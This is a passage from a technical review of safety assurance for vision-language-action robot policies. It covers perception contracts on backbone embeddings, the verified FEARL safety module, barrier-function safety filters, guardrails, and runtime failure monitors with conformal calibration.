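where H is the action expert, v is the speed of the motion it produces, and k is a known speed limit that falls to zero at the braking distance. Rho's expert reads about 1.6 million numbers, and its training doesn't impose any such limit. (Restricting the embeddings to a numerical range is another kind of contract, but the range doesn't depend on where the person is.)

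One could also skip the readout and allow exactly those embeddings that lead to safe motion:

$$M^*(x)=\{z:\ H(z)\ \text{keeps the robot safe in state } x\}$$

This set satisfies correctness by definition, and it is the closest equivalent of the quotient for a backbone. So a requirement on the embeddings can be derived, but an engineer can generally tell whether an embedding meets it only by running the action expert and checking the motion, which tests the whole policy. The set also changes whenever the developer retrains the expert.

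#### A controller built around a readout

Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, come closest to a working contract on embeddings. They take the features of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, and train a projection p that reduces them to a few numbers. Training pushes these numbers towards a linear function Cx of the robot's true state x, which includes quantities such as position. It also rewards projections from which a controller can recover the state over several steps. They then freeze the projection and fit a limit b(x) on its error:

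$$\lVert p(\psi(y))-Cx\rVert_\infty\le b(x)$$

where y is the image and ψ(y) its features. The controller receives the image only through p(ψ(y)). Leeman and colleagues compute it from the equations of motion so that the robot stays within its constraints for every error the limit allows, which is the correctness condition of a perception contract.

In 750 simulated runs, a car controlled this way violated a constraint 1.6% of the time, compared with 6.5% for a controller designed as if perception were perfect. A simulated quadrotor had no violations with either controller. The method also steered a real wheeled robot safely around obstacles. The theorem guarantees no violations if its conditions hold, so at least one condition presumably failed in some of the car's runs. The error limit is a likely candidate, because it is fitted to data and the fit tolerates outliers. Conformal prediction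 could give this limit a statistical guarantee.

Leeman and colleagues need to refit only b(x) in a new environment, without retraining the projection. A similar method would help a robot company that had to reassess a backbone after each adaptation. But the proof depends on known equations of motion and a short list of state variables, four in the case of the car. A robot that picks up mugs in a kitchen would need equations for grasping, spilling and people's movements, and engineers train policies from demonstrations largely to avoid writing such equations.

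### Policies that act through readable outputs

A developer could instead keep a learned policy but place a readable output between the backbone and the action expert. If the expert receives nothing else from the backbone or the cameras, the output is a bottleneck, and a perception contract can apply to it.

| Readable output | Requirement it permits | Source of correct values | What the expert can't see |
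|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the image | The grasp point is within 5 pixels of the handle | A person's marks, or a simulator | Depth, unless a depth camera supplies it |
| A path for the gripper | The path stays 0.30 m from any person | Measured positions of people | Changes after the prediction |
| Boxes around objects | The box contains the whole person | Labelled images, as for SMIRK | Distance and exact shape |
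| Named quantities (a concept bottleneck) | Distance to a person is at most 0.20 m too high | A tape measure or motion capture | Anything not on the list |

Of these, named quantities suit the stopping example best because the list can include the distance. An expert that received only points on the mug and the tray could move the mug but could not slow down for a person. The developer therefore has to anticipate every hazard when choosing the outputs.

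Training can also make a bottleneck encode information that its label doesn't describe. For example, the last digits of a distance might encode the colour of the mug if that helped the expert. This would make the output harder to interpret but would not undermine a perception contract, because the contract requires correctness for every value within the tolerance, whatever the last digits encode.

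The main objection to a bottleneck is that it discards information the expert could have used. Published results suggest that readable outputs by themselves need not reduce performance. *Wiring Matters* (2026) adds an affordance head, which marks where in the image the robot should act, to an existing policy. Average success rose from 93.1% to 96.2%, with the largest gains on goal-directed and longer tasks. The way the head was trained mattered more than its presence, since success fell to 85.5% when training the head also changed the backbone. *ACoT-VLA* (2026) gives its policy explicit guidance as actions and reports a rise from 96.9% to 98.3%. A variant that draws implicit guidance from the backbone's internal representations reached 98.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on an explicit output.

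Neither result measures how much performance a strict bottleneck would lose. In *Wiring Matters*, the action side receives the affordance output in addition to the original visual features. With one initialisation, the weight on the affordance connection settled at only a few percent of the size of the direct path. The policy can therefore produce a correct readable output while basing its actions on other information, as with MolmoAct2-Think's depth codes.

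Choosing a readable feature after training does not ensure that the action expert depends on it. When Grant and colleagues removed features of π0.5 that they had selected for matching a concept, success on one LIBERO suite stayed at 93%. Removing a feature selected for its correlation with the motor commands lowered success by 14 percentage points, but that feature carried little information about the concept. If the expert must depend on a named quantity, the developer probably has to build that dependence into the architecture.

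### Contracts proposed for embodied AI

*ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts for the modules that developers combine in ROS, a widely used robot software framework. ROS already checks message types, but two modules that use the same type can still fail together. For example, a grasping module may report an object's position relative to the robot's base while a handover module needs it relative to the camera. An ECM contract therefore describes a module's inputs and outputs, behavioural assumptions, hardware requirements, permissions, recovery from failure and version.

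To test the idea, Qin and colleagues reconstructed contracts from published interfaces and checked whether they predicted bugs that other people had documented. The contracts caught 10 of 32 bugs in one collection and 10 of 16 in another, while the best existing checks caught at most 19%. The contracts raised no false alarms on the compatible combinations used as controls. Most of the advantage came from detecting conflicts over hardware and documented interface changes between versions. The behavioural part added little to checks that ROS 2 already makes, and the parts on permissions and recovery have not yet been shown to be useful on documented bugs.

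A contract of this kind for a backbone could record which layer the expert reads, the array shape, the required processor and the exact version of the weights. This would prevent mistakes such as connecting an expert to the wrong layer. But it would still lack a description of the backbone's behaviour, which is where these contracts contributed least. A version check based on interface changes would also probably accept a fine-tuned backbone, because fine-tuning leaves the names and shapes unchanged.

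*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes replacing latent embeddings at the interface with a symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, positions and relations. The interface specification would define units, coordinate systems, uncertainty and the treatment of unknown objects. An engineer could then write a stopping-distance contract directly. If a new perception model met the same contract, the team might not have to verify the whole robot again.

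In this proposal, a foundation model supplies descriptions and candidate plans but doesn't control the robot directly. This architecture differs from a VLA policy, whose developers chose embeddings partly to avoid deciding in advance which facts matter. The proposal is a research agenda with no experiment, so it doesn't measure what a robot would lose by adopting it. It acknowledges that a symbolic record can have the right format and still misdescribe the scene, and that a contract specification states what a component should do but doesn't guarantee that the component does it.

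#### How often published guarantees mention the network

Someone who wants to write the assumptions for a backbone will find few models to copy. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They describe an assumption as the link between a proof about a model and a claim about the real machine:

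$$\text{proof about the model} \ \wedge\ \text{assumption} \ \Rightarrow\ \text{guarantee for the machine}$$

Assumptions about the system model made up 53.8% of the survey's labels, while those about sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare even for safety and performance guarantees, where the systems often include networks. The few that appeared mostly described properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Most papers treated the network as an ordinary smooth function or as part of a general model, which makes it hard to tell whether the network was responsible when a guarantee fails.

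The survey covers research papers, not safety cases for products, and some assumptions about perception may be implicit in the papers' larger models. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) concludes that newer contracts, which use probabilities or neural networks, do not yet offer a complete or straightforward way to specify vision-based systems. It also describes perception contracts as bounds on a vision-based state estimator, so they require a component that estimates a named physical state. For the stopping example, the missing assumption would be that a fixed probe, reading one layer of a fixed version of the backbone, overestimates the distance to a person by no more than 0.20 metres in the kitchens where the robot will work.

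## Can the robot be kept safe whatever the backbone outputs?

A contract can also require very little of the backbone, for example only that every number in the embedding lie between −1 and 1. That can be enough for a safety proof if the rest of the policy behaves safely for every embedding in that range. The rest of the policy then needs another source of information about obstacles, such as a distance sensor.

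Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) built policies on this principle in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*. They call the design FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning).

### How FEARL works

FEARL divides the policy into a large controller and a small safety module. The controller contains the backbone and receives the images and the instruction. In one version, the backbone comes from SmolVLA, a small open vision-language-action policy, and has about 256 million parameters. An adapter reduces the representation just before SmolVLA's action head to 16 numbers, and a tanh function bounds each one between −1 and 1. The result is an embedding z in [−1, 1]¹⁶, and nobody has to define what the 16 numbers mean.

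The safety module replaces the action head. It is a network with two layers of 32 units that takes z and a vector s of safety-sensor readings as input. For indoor navigation, s holds 11 distances of up to 3 metres, measured by a LiDAR (a laser range scanner) across the half-circle in front of a wheeled robot. The module outputs one of three actions: turn left, turn right or drive forward.

The safety rules refer only to the distances and the action. For example, if the three leftmost distances are all 0.2 metres or less, the robot must not turn left or drive forward. Let R be such a region of sensor readings and A_R the set of actions forbidden there. The module must satisfy

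$$\forall s\in R,\ \ \forall z\in[-1,1]^{16}:\quad \arg\max_a\ \pi_S(a\mid s,z)\ \notin\ A_R$$

where π_S(a | s, z) is the probability that the module assigns to action a. Because the property covers all values of z, it doesn't matter whether the backbone has misread the scene or whether a developer has just fine-tuned it. The module must still avoid driving into the wall.

### What the verifier establishes

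Checking the property means searching a space of 27 inputs, made up of 11 distances and 16 embedding coordinates. Corsi and colleagues extended ε-ProVe, a verifier introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). ε-ProVe starts with the whole input domain as one box and runs the network on random points in it, 3,500 per box in FEARL's simulations. If the network acts safely at every sampled point, ε-ProVe certifies the box. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in half along one input and repeats the test on each half.

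Random points can miss a small unsafe pocket. If more than a fraction ρ of the box is unsafe, the probability that n random points all miss the unsafe part is less than (1 − ρ)ⁿ. For ρ = 0.005 and n = 3,500, this is about 2.4 in 100 million. For all the certified boxes together, FEARL's target is

$$\Pr\left(\frac{\mu(X_{\text{cert}}\cap X_{\text{viol}})}{\mu(X_{\text{cert}})}\le 0.005\right)\ \ge\ 0.9999$$

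where μ measures volume, X_cert is the certified region and X_viol contains the inputs at which the module breaks a rule. By the single-box formula, 3,500 points per box support 99.99% confidence for about 4,000 boxes. FEARL allows up to 20 successive cuts, which could produce about a million boxes, and the confidence would then be about 97.5%.

The property covers every embedding, but the certificate allows exceptions in up to 0.5% of the certified volume. A small volume does not guarantee rare violations, because a backbone doesn't spread its outputs evenly over the 16-dimensional box. If its embeddings for one particular kitchen fall in an unsafe pocket, the module could break the rule there every time. Corsi and colleagues prove a bound on the violation rate β that takes this into account:

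$$\beta\ \le\ \rho\,\bar d\,\mu(X_{\text{cert}})$$

Here d̄ is the highest density of the robot's visits anywhere in the domain, and it equals 1 if the visits are spread evenly. With 91.2% of the domain certified, the bound is 0.46% for evenly spread visits. If the robot spends all its time in 1% of the domain, d̄ is at least 100 and the bound is at least 46%.

An exact verifier would remove this uncertainty. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used one, Marabou, to recheck every box that ε-ProVe had certified, because they considered sampling insufficient for a guarantee. Their five best policies for a simple navigation task had no collisions in 100 trials, but formal verification found inputs that would make each one act unsafely. FEARL's safety module has only 64 hidden units, so an exact check may well be feasible.

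For rules as simple as FEARL's, a program could also compare the 11 distances with the thresholds before every action. Safety would then no longer depend on the sampling. The certificate could still be used to estimate, before deployment, how often such a check might have to overrule the policy.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

FEARL uses a runtime check, called a shield, only outside the certified region. If the module chooses a forbidden action there, the shield replaces it with a permitted one. The table gives success and violation rates for four policies that Corsi and colleagues tested in simulation, first without the shield and then with it.

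| Task and controller | Domain certified | Violations | Success | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground, language and vision models | 99.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor navigation, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% → 0.0% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor navigation, SmolVLA backbone | 91.2% | 2.7% → 0.0% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor navigation, vision model | 82.7% | 1.6% → 0.0% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 0.74% |

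The shield eliminated the violations, but with the SmolVLA backbone it lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points. It replaced only 1.13% of that policy's actions, or about six in an episode that runs the maximum 500 steps, so a few replacements may be enough to keep a robot from its goal. Corsi and colleagues prove a limit on how much performance can be lost, but it is too loose to be useful here. If visits are spread evenly, it still allows a loss of 500 × 0.088 = 44 times the highest possible return.

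FEARL also ran on a real Stretch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. This version used a language model and a position tracker instead of SmolVLA, so the experiment didn't test a vision-language backbone. In 18 episodes with the shield, the robot had no collisions and reached its goal 61.1% of the time. Without the shield, the success rate was the same, but 27.8% of episodes ended in a collision. If there were also 18 episodes without the shield, that is five collisions. If the shield had no effect, all five would fall in the unshielded episodes only about 2% of the time.

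The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the shield helps, but weak evidence about how safe the robot is. If p is the true probability of a collision per episode, the 95% upper bound from 18 clean episodes is

$$(1-p)^{18}\ge 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\le 1-0.05^{1/18}\approx 0.153$$

A robot that collides in 15% of episodes could still have produced this result.

The certificate for the physical robot is also weaker than those for the simulations. Corsi and colleagues report certifying 77.1% of the domain with 100 sample points, a limit of 0.5% and a confidence of 97.6%. These three settings seem inconsistent, because by the formula above, 100 clean samples give only 39% confidence in that limit, even for a single box.

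### What the contract buys and what it leaves out

The certificate's main benefit is that it depends only on the safety module's weights. A company can fine-tune or replace the backbone, and the certificate remains valid as long as the module stays the same and the tanh function bounds its input. A probe or a tolerance on embeddings would need retesting after each change. In the SmolVLA version, training also changed the safety module, so retraining would require a new certificate, but the original verification took only about 45 minutes.

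This independence comes from a very narrow interface. FEARL's safety module receives 16 numbers from the backbone and chooses among three actions, whereas Rho's action expert receives about 1.6 million numbers and produces continuous motion for two arms. Verification would be much harder with an interface that large. Even in FEARL, 20 cuts are too few to halve the range of each of the 27 inputs once. Corsi and colleagues think the framework can be applied to continuous control, but all their experiments use discrete actions.

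The contract also doesn't require the backbone to be useful. A backbone that always output zeros would satisfy it, although the robot would probably never find its goal.

The proof also depends on the sensor readings and the rules being adequate, and FEARL's indoor set-up has several gaps:

- The rays are 18 degrees apart, and a rule applies only when all the distances it lists are short. For an obstacle straight ahead, the rule lists three neighbouring rays, which span about 12 centimetres at a range of 0.2 metres. A table leg could be too thin to trigger it.
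- If a ray returns no valid reading, the software on the physical robot records 3 metres of free space. A shiny surface that deflects the laser could therefore go undetected.
- The software averages the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. If an obstacle suddenly appears 0.2 metres away, a five-scan average takes about half a second to fall to 0.2. At the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 metres per second, the robot covers 12 centimetres in that time.
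- If obstacles are within 0.2 metres on both the far left and the far right, the rules forbid all three actions, and the robot has no action for stopping.

An engineer can find and fix such gaps with ordinary methods, because distances and times have units. She could add rays, treat a missing reading as an obstacle, and give the robot a stop action.

Better distance sensing wouldn't help with every hazard. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup that a robot shouldn't place near the edge of a table. A LiDAR can measure the distance to the table but can't detect that the cup is fragile or that the edge is a bad place for it. The backbone may well represent both facts, but FEARL's proof can't rely on either because it must hold for every embedding.

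### Filters on the final action

FEARL requires the developer to replace the policy's action head and train the new one. A safety filter leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its commands just before they reach the motors. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a robot state x, the filter permits only commands u for which

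$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x)$$

and chooses the permitted command closest to the policy's own. Suppose h is the distance to an obstacle and α is 10 per second. The gripper may then approach at up to 0.5 metres per second from 5 centimetres away and at up to 0.1 from 1 centimetre away. At contact it may not move any closer. The rule is the same whatever embedding produced the command.

The filter still needs the obstacles' positions. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called AEGIS, in which a separate vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle. A detector and depth cameras locate it, and the software fits an ellipsoid around it. AEGIS protects only the gripper assembly and computes the obstacle's position once, at the start.

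Later filters cover more of the arm or follow moving obstacles. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) adds the wrist and forearm and tracks the obstacle from frame to frame. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds a map of all occupied space from depth sensors and checks points over the whole robot. It also adds points on any object the gripper picks up, since that object can hit things too. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, which tracks every movable object and treats all of them as obstacles except the one the policy is reaching for.

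All four filters were tested with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO (LIBERO with added obstacles) or extensions of it. The test conditions differ, so the filters can't be ranked from the table.

| Filter | Obstacles | Episodes with a collision, π0.5 alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Stationary | 82.9% | 31.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Stationary and moving | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| KNOWS | Moving | 76.3% | 26.9% |
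| VLPSA | Stationary | 76.9% | 8.8% |

Filtering can increase task success. With AEGIS, success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered policy knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. But a filter can push the arm into positions that the policy rarely saw in training, and Hu and colleagues report that the policy may then behave erratically and fail to recover.

Collisions still occur because the mathematical guarantees depend on accurate perception. AEGIS's theorem assumes that the ellipsoid completely encloses the obstacle, but the software discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the centre to remove outliers, which can make the obstacle look smaller than it is. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to such perception errors, and some to parts of the arm that AEGIS doesn't protect. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee likewise holds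 only if the estimate of the obstacles' shape is conservative. These assumptions are in effect perception contracts on the filter's own sensors and models.

Agarwal and Raghunathan describe their reduction in collisions as an empirical result rather than a guarantee. Their filter updates the obstacle's position only every fifth control step. If it can't find a safe command, it executes the policy's original command. KNOWS makes an emergency stop in that case, which an assessor would probably prefer for an arm near people.

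### Do guardrails make a backbone specification unnecessary?

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that the authority to stop a robot should lie outside its learned model. Their design has a monitoring layer, a decision gate that rejects unsuitable plans, and an action gate that corrects dangerous motor commands. Every command must pass through this guardrail before reaching the motors. The guardrail should share no weights or training objectives with the model it supervises, and its monitors should rely on latent embeddings only if the model explicitly exposes them.

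On this view, an assessor can show that the robot is safe without specifying the backbone's embeddings. The standards partly support this. If an independent guardrail performs every safety function, a developer can argue under IEC 61508 that the policy is ordinary software, and the requirements for reused safety software would then apply to the guardrail.

The argument works well for hazards that the guardrail can measure by itself. A certified scanner that stops the arm when anyone comes within a fixed distance doesn't need any information about the robot's task. But such a stop would make many household tasks impossible, because a robot has to come close to a person's hand to give them a mug. Even a collision filter has to make an exception for the object the robot is allowed to touch, and which object that is depends on the instruction.

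Other hazards depend even more on meaning. Kim and colleagues point out that a physical filter can't recognise why handing over a knife is dangerous. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lists failures that can't be reduced to a fixed distance, including spilling a liquid, destabilising a stack and placing something heavy on a fragile surface. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) also calls for guardrails that take context into account.

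A guardrail therefore needs a model that recognises such situations, and someone has to show that this model is right. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, engineers can check a verifier trained on task data against real outcomes on the robot it will supervise, but a verifier that relies on general pretraining alone has to work on new robots and tasks before any such check is possible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that guardrails built on foundation models may share training data with the policy and fail in the same situations.

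The remaining specification problem is easier than the original one if the guardrail's model has a readable output. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The monitor outputs a region around the child that the robot must not enter, and the action gate keeps the pan 1.0 metre away instead of the usual 0.3. An engineer can test whether the monitor recognises hot pans and locates children accurately, because people can label both in a recording. She could write requirements for the monitor much like those for SMIRK's pedestrian detector.

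The original problem returns when the filter gets its information from the policy. KNOWS identifies the target by reading a single attention head in π0.5, which Park and colleagues chose after recording four episodes. Reading the head takes less than a millisecond per step. If no object clearly stands out, the filter treats everything as an obstacle. With moving obstacles, its collision rate was about 44 percentage points lower than that of a filter that recorded the obstacle's position only at the start. But if the head clearly picks out the wrong object, the filter stops protecting that object. An assessor would therefore need to set a requirement on the head, such as a limit on how often it picks the wrong object, and test it again after each fine-tuning.

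The filter that Tabbara and colleagues propose depends on the backbone even more. A user states a constraint in words, and a learned critic estimates whether the next action would violate it. The critic's input is the average of the embeddings from π0.5's own backbone. In simulation the filter reduced violations, and it partly transferred to constraints it wasn't trained on. But if the backbone fails to represent a fragile glass, both the policy and the filter lack the information needed to protect it.

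## Can embeddings be checked while the robot runs?

Nobody can prove in advance that a readout of the embeddings will overestimate the distance to a person by at most 0.20 metres in every kitchen the robot enters. A runtime monitor, which is a program that checks signals during operation and raises an alarm or stops the robot, could make such a proof unnecessary. The safety argument would then rest on a weaker condition:

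$$\text{assumption holds}\ \ \vee\ \ \text{monitor stops the robot in time}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{guarantee}$$

Run-time checking works well for a condition that a program can compute, such as every number lying between −1 and 1. The error in a distance estimate is harder to check because computing it requires the true distance. Most published monitors therefore compute a substitute score s from the policy's activations at each step and raise an alarm when s reaches a threshold h.

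### Distance from the training embeddings

One such score measures how unusual the current activations are. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, run a policy's fine-tuning data through it once and record the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features. For each new feature vector z, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$d^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

A deviation adds more to the Mahalanobis distance in a direction where the training data varied little. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first and 25 in the second. The distance also stays the same when an invertible matrix changes the coordinates, because μ and Σ change along with z. A limit on the distance therefore avoids the main problem with a limit on coordinate 1,007. The team has to recompute μ and Σ after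 each fine-tuning, which took about an hour for π0.5.

This detector's results depend heavily on the policy. On LIBERO-Plus, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught every failure of a smaller policy called X-VLA. It caught only 20% to 44% of π0.5's failures, depending on the task suite, and about half of its alarms on π0.5 were false. Adding a second signal, the disagreement between overlapping action chunks, raised detection on π0.5 to between 78% and 94%, but that signal comes from the planned motions rather than the embeddings.

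Unfamiliar scenes don't always cause failures, and a policy can fail confidently in a familiar scene. Seligmann and colleagues note that their method can miss failures where the policy ignores an instruction. When π0.5 reached for the ketchup although the instruction named the milk, both the scene and the motion resembled its training data, so a monitor of this kind would probably not have detected the failure.

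### Classifiers trained on failures

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on successful and failed episodes, labeled only by outcome. The episodes come from OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST in simulation, and from 13 tasks on a real arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. On tasks left out of training, its best version reached an AUROC of 0.78 averaged over the simulated settings, compared with 0.67 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.74 for the best distance measure. On familiar tasks, the network and the distance measures performed about equally well.

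Labelling every step of a failed episode as a failure mislabels the steps before anything went wrong. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, instead require the highest score in a failed episode to exceed the highest score in a successful one, so the detector has to learn when the failure happens. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the proportion of successes that raise no alarm. On unseen tasks it was 83% for OpenVLA and 89% for π0, against 78% and 80% for the better version of SAFE. For π0.5 on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, it was 71%, against 70% for a simple nearest-neighbour distance. On a real arm, it was 91% and 97% on two sets of unseen tasks. These results used alarm thresholds aimed at false-alarm rates of 15% to 25%, which would be disruptive in a kitchen.

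Detecting a failure by the time it happens appears to be much harder than recognising it afterwards. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called VLA-TuG and counts a detection only if it comes no later than the labelled time of failure. A general vision-language model supplied those times for 3,180 simulated episodes. The score is the early-detection rate averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. On unseen kinds of manipulation, VLA-TuG scored 39.0% and the recurrent version of SAFE scored 30.1%. On unseen real-robot tasks, they scored 25.8% and 25.1% respectively.

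An assessor of the backbone needs to know where each detector gets its input. The detectors from *SAFE*, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* and Seligmann and colleagues read the features just before the motion output, which in policies like π0 lie inside the action expert, so their alarms concern the whole policy. VLA-TuG reads layer 16 of GR00T N1.7's backbone, the layer whose output goes to the action side, so it monitors the interface between the two.

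### Probes for task progress

Collecting failures is expensive, and sometimes dangerous. *Progress Probes $P^2$* needs only successes. In a successful episode of T steps, the fraction of time remaining at step t is 1 − t/T. A linear probe learns to estimate this fraction from π0.5's backbone activations. The monitor then compares the estimate ζ̂ with the fraction expected from the average successful length μ_T:

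$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1-\frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

If successful runs take 200 steps on average, a normal run has 0.25 of its time left at step 150. If the probe reads 0.60, the score is 0.35, which means the robot is behind schedule.

The researchers trained the probe on 300 successful episodes of six VLABench tasks and tested it on 600 episodes, half of them failures. The table shows how many failures each monitor had caught by successive points in the episode, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Robometer is a separate vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that judges progress from video. It was fine-tuned here on successes and failures.

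| Monitor | By 25% of the episode | By 50% | By 75% | By the end | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% of the episode |
| SAFE, feed-forward | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, recurrent | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% | 56% |

The progress probe is competitive for a monitor that has never seen a failure, but it missed 36% of them.

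Some of the monitor's success may come from elapsed time. The score would rise with t even if the probe's output never changed, so an unusually long episode would eventually trigger an alarm, and failed episodes often run until the time limit. The comparison did not include a monitor that only counts steps, so it is hard to tell how much the embeddings contribute. They probably contribute something, since the AUROC was 0.93 with π0.5's activations and 0.88 with those of PaliGemma, the same backbone before robot training.

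The researchers tested 120 episodes of six tasks on a real arm. The average AUROC for distinguishing failed moments from normal ones was 0.78. For pouring coffee beans it was only 0.26, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that a spill affects too small a part of the image to change the activations much. However, the same task scored 0.84 when they left it out of training, so results from 20 episodes per task are probably unstable.

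### Setting the threshold with conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold from the scores of successful episodes. An engineer records the highest score in each of n episodes and sorts them. For a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 99 episodes and a 5% target, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the robot completes another successful episode under the same conditions, that episode's highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only in the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. The calculation works for any score and any policy.

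Small calibration sets give poor thresholds. A 5% false-alarm target requires at least 19 successful episodes, and with 19 or 20 the threshold is the highest score among them. Seligmann and colleagues had 20 for each real-robot task, and their distance detector caught only 3% of π0.5's failures on a block-placing task. They note that a single outlier in a set this small can raise the threshold a lot. A target of one false alarm in 1,000 episodes would require at least 999 successes.

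The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any particular set of 99 episodes may have a higher false-alarm rate. If the episodes are independent, the binomial distribution gives about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 9%.

The rate applies to whole episodes, so it is stricter than the same rate applied to individual steps. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of individual steps. When part of the image was blacked out, their probe recognised the steps just before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972, although they fitted and tested it on the same tasks and starting positions. With unaltered images, it gave 3.32 warnings per episode. OpenVLA succeeded in 57% of those episodes, so some of the warnings may have been justified, but an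 operator would soon learn to ignore warnings this frequent.

More importantly, this calibration uses only successes, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch failures. A detector that outputs random scores, calibrated on 99 successful episodes with a 5% false-alarm target, would meet that target but catch only 5% of failures.

The guarantee can also fail when the scene or task changes. Podolinsky and colleagues set a 20% target and measured false-alarm rates of 19% on familiar tasks and 37% on unseen ones. They therefore used a different method, Learn-then-Test, which calibrates on failures as well and bounds two rates at once:

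$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{FPR}\le\alpha\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{early}}\ge\beta\big)\ \ge\ 0.9$$

FPR is the false-alarm rate and TPR_early is the proportion of failures caught in time. If no threshold meets both targets, the method returns none, which is more informative for an assessor than a threshold that doesn't work. With a 20% false-alarm limit, it could certify a 35% early-detection rate in 7 of the 14 data splits. Both rates held on familiar tasks in all of those splits, but this guarantee too requires new episodes to resemble the calibration ones.

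A guarantee on both rates also shows how far to trust an alarm. If a proportion π of episodes fail, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})\ \ge\ \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Somewhat more than half of the calibration episodes were failures, so at least 71% of alarms would be genuine. For a robot that fails in 1% of episodes, the same α and β guarantee only that at least 1.7% of alarms would be genuine.

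### Failure sets in a world model

An alarm may come too late for the robot to avoid the failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, try to act while the failure can still be avoided. They first train a world model, a network that encodes the camera image as a latent state z and predicts how an action will change it. People or a simulator then label images as safe or unsafe, for example by whether sweets have spilled from an open bag. A classifier ℓ learns to give positive values to safe states and negative values to failures, and the method then treats any state with a negative value as a failure.

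The reachability calculation finds the states from which failure is unavoidable:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. Suppose the bag is intact and ℓ is 0.5. Pulling it slowly leads to a state with a V of 0.4, and yanking it leads to −0.3. The current V is then min(0.5, 0.4) = 0.4, so the robot can still avoid a spill. Just after a yank, nothing may have fallen out yet and ℓ might be 0.2, but V is −0.3 because no action can save the sweets. The filter lets the robot's own policy act while V is positive and otherwise switches to the action with the highest value.

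If the world model and classifier were correct and the equation were solved exactly, the robot could stay out of the failure set from every state with a positive V. Nakamura and colleagues approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. They say that even an optimal solution would give an assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and classifier.

The approximation performed well in the reported tests. For a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, where an exact answer is available, the filter's output nearly matched that answer, with an F1 score of 0.984 (1 is perfect). The filter also reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an imitation-trained policy alone. On a real arm, it corrected a human operator's motions that would have spilled the sweets, including when the bag was a different colour.

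This method comes closer to a specification than a distance does, because a person can check whether a label such as "spilled" is right. But the classifier may not detect kinds of harm that nobody labelled. The filter also takes its own world model's latent states as input, so it sets no requirement on the embeddings that a VLA policy's backbone passes to the action expert.

### What a monitor can contribute to a specification

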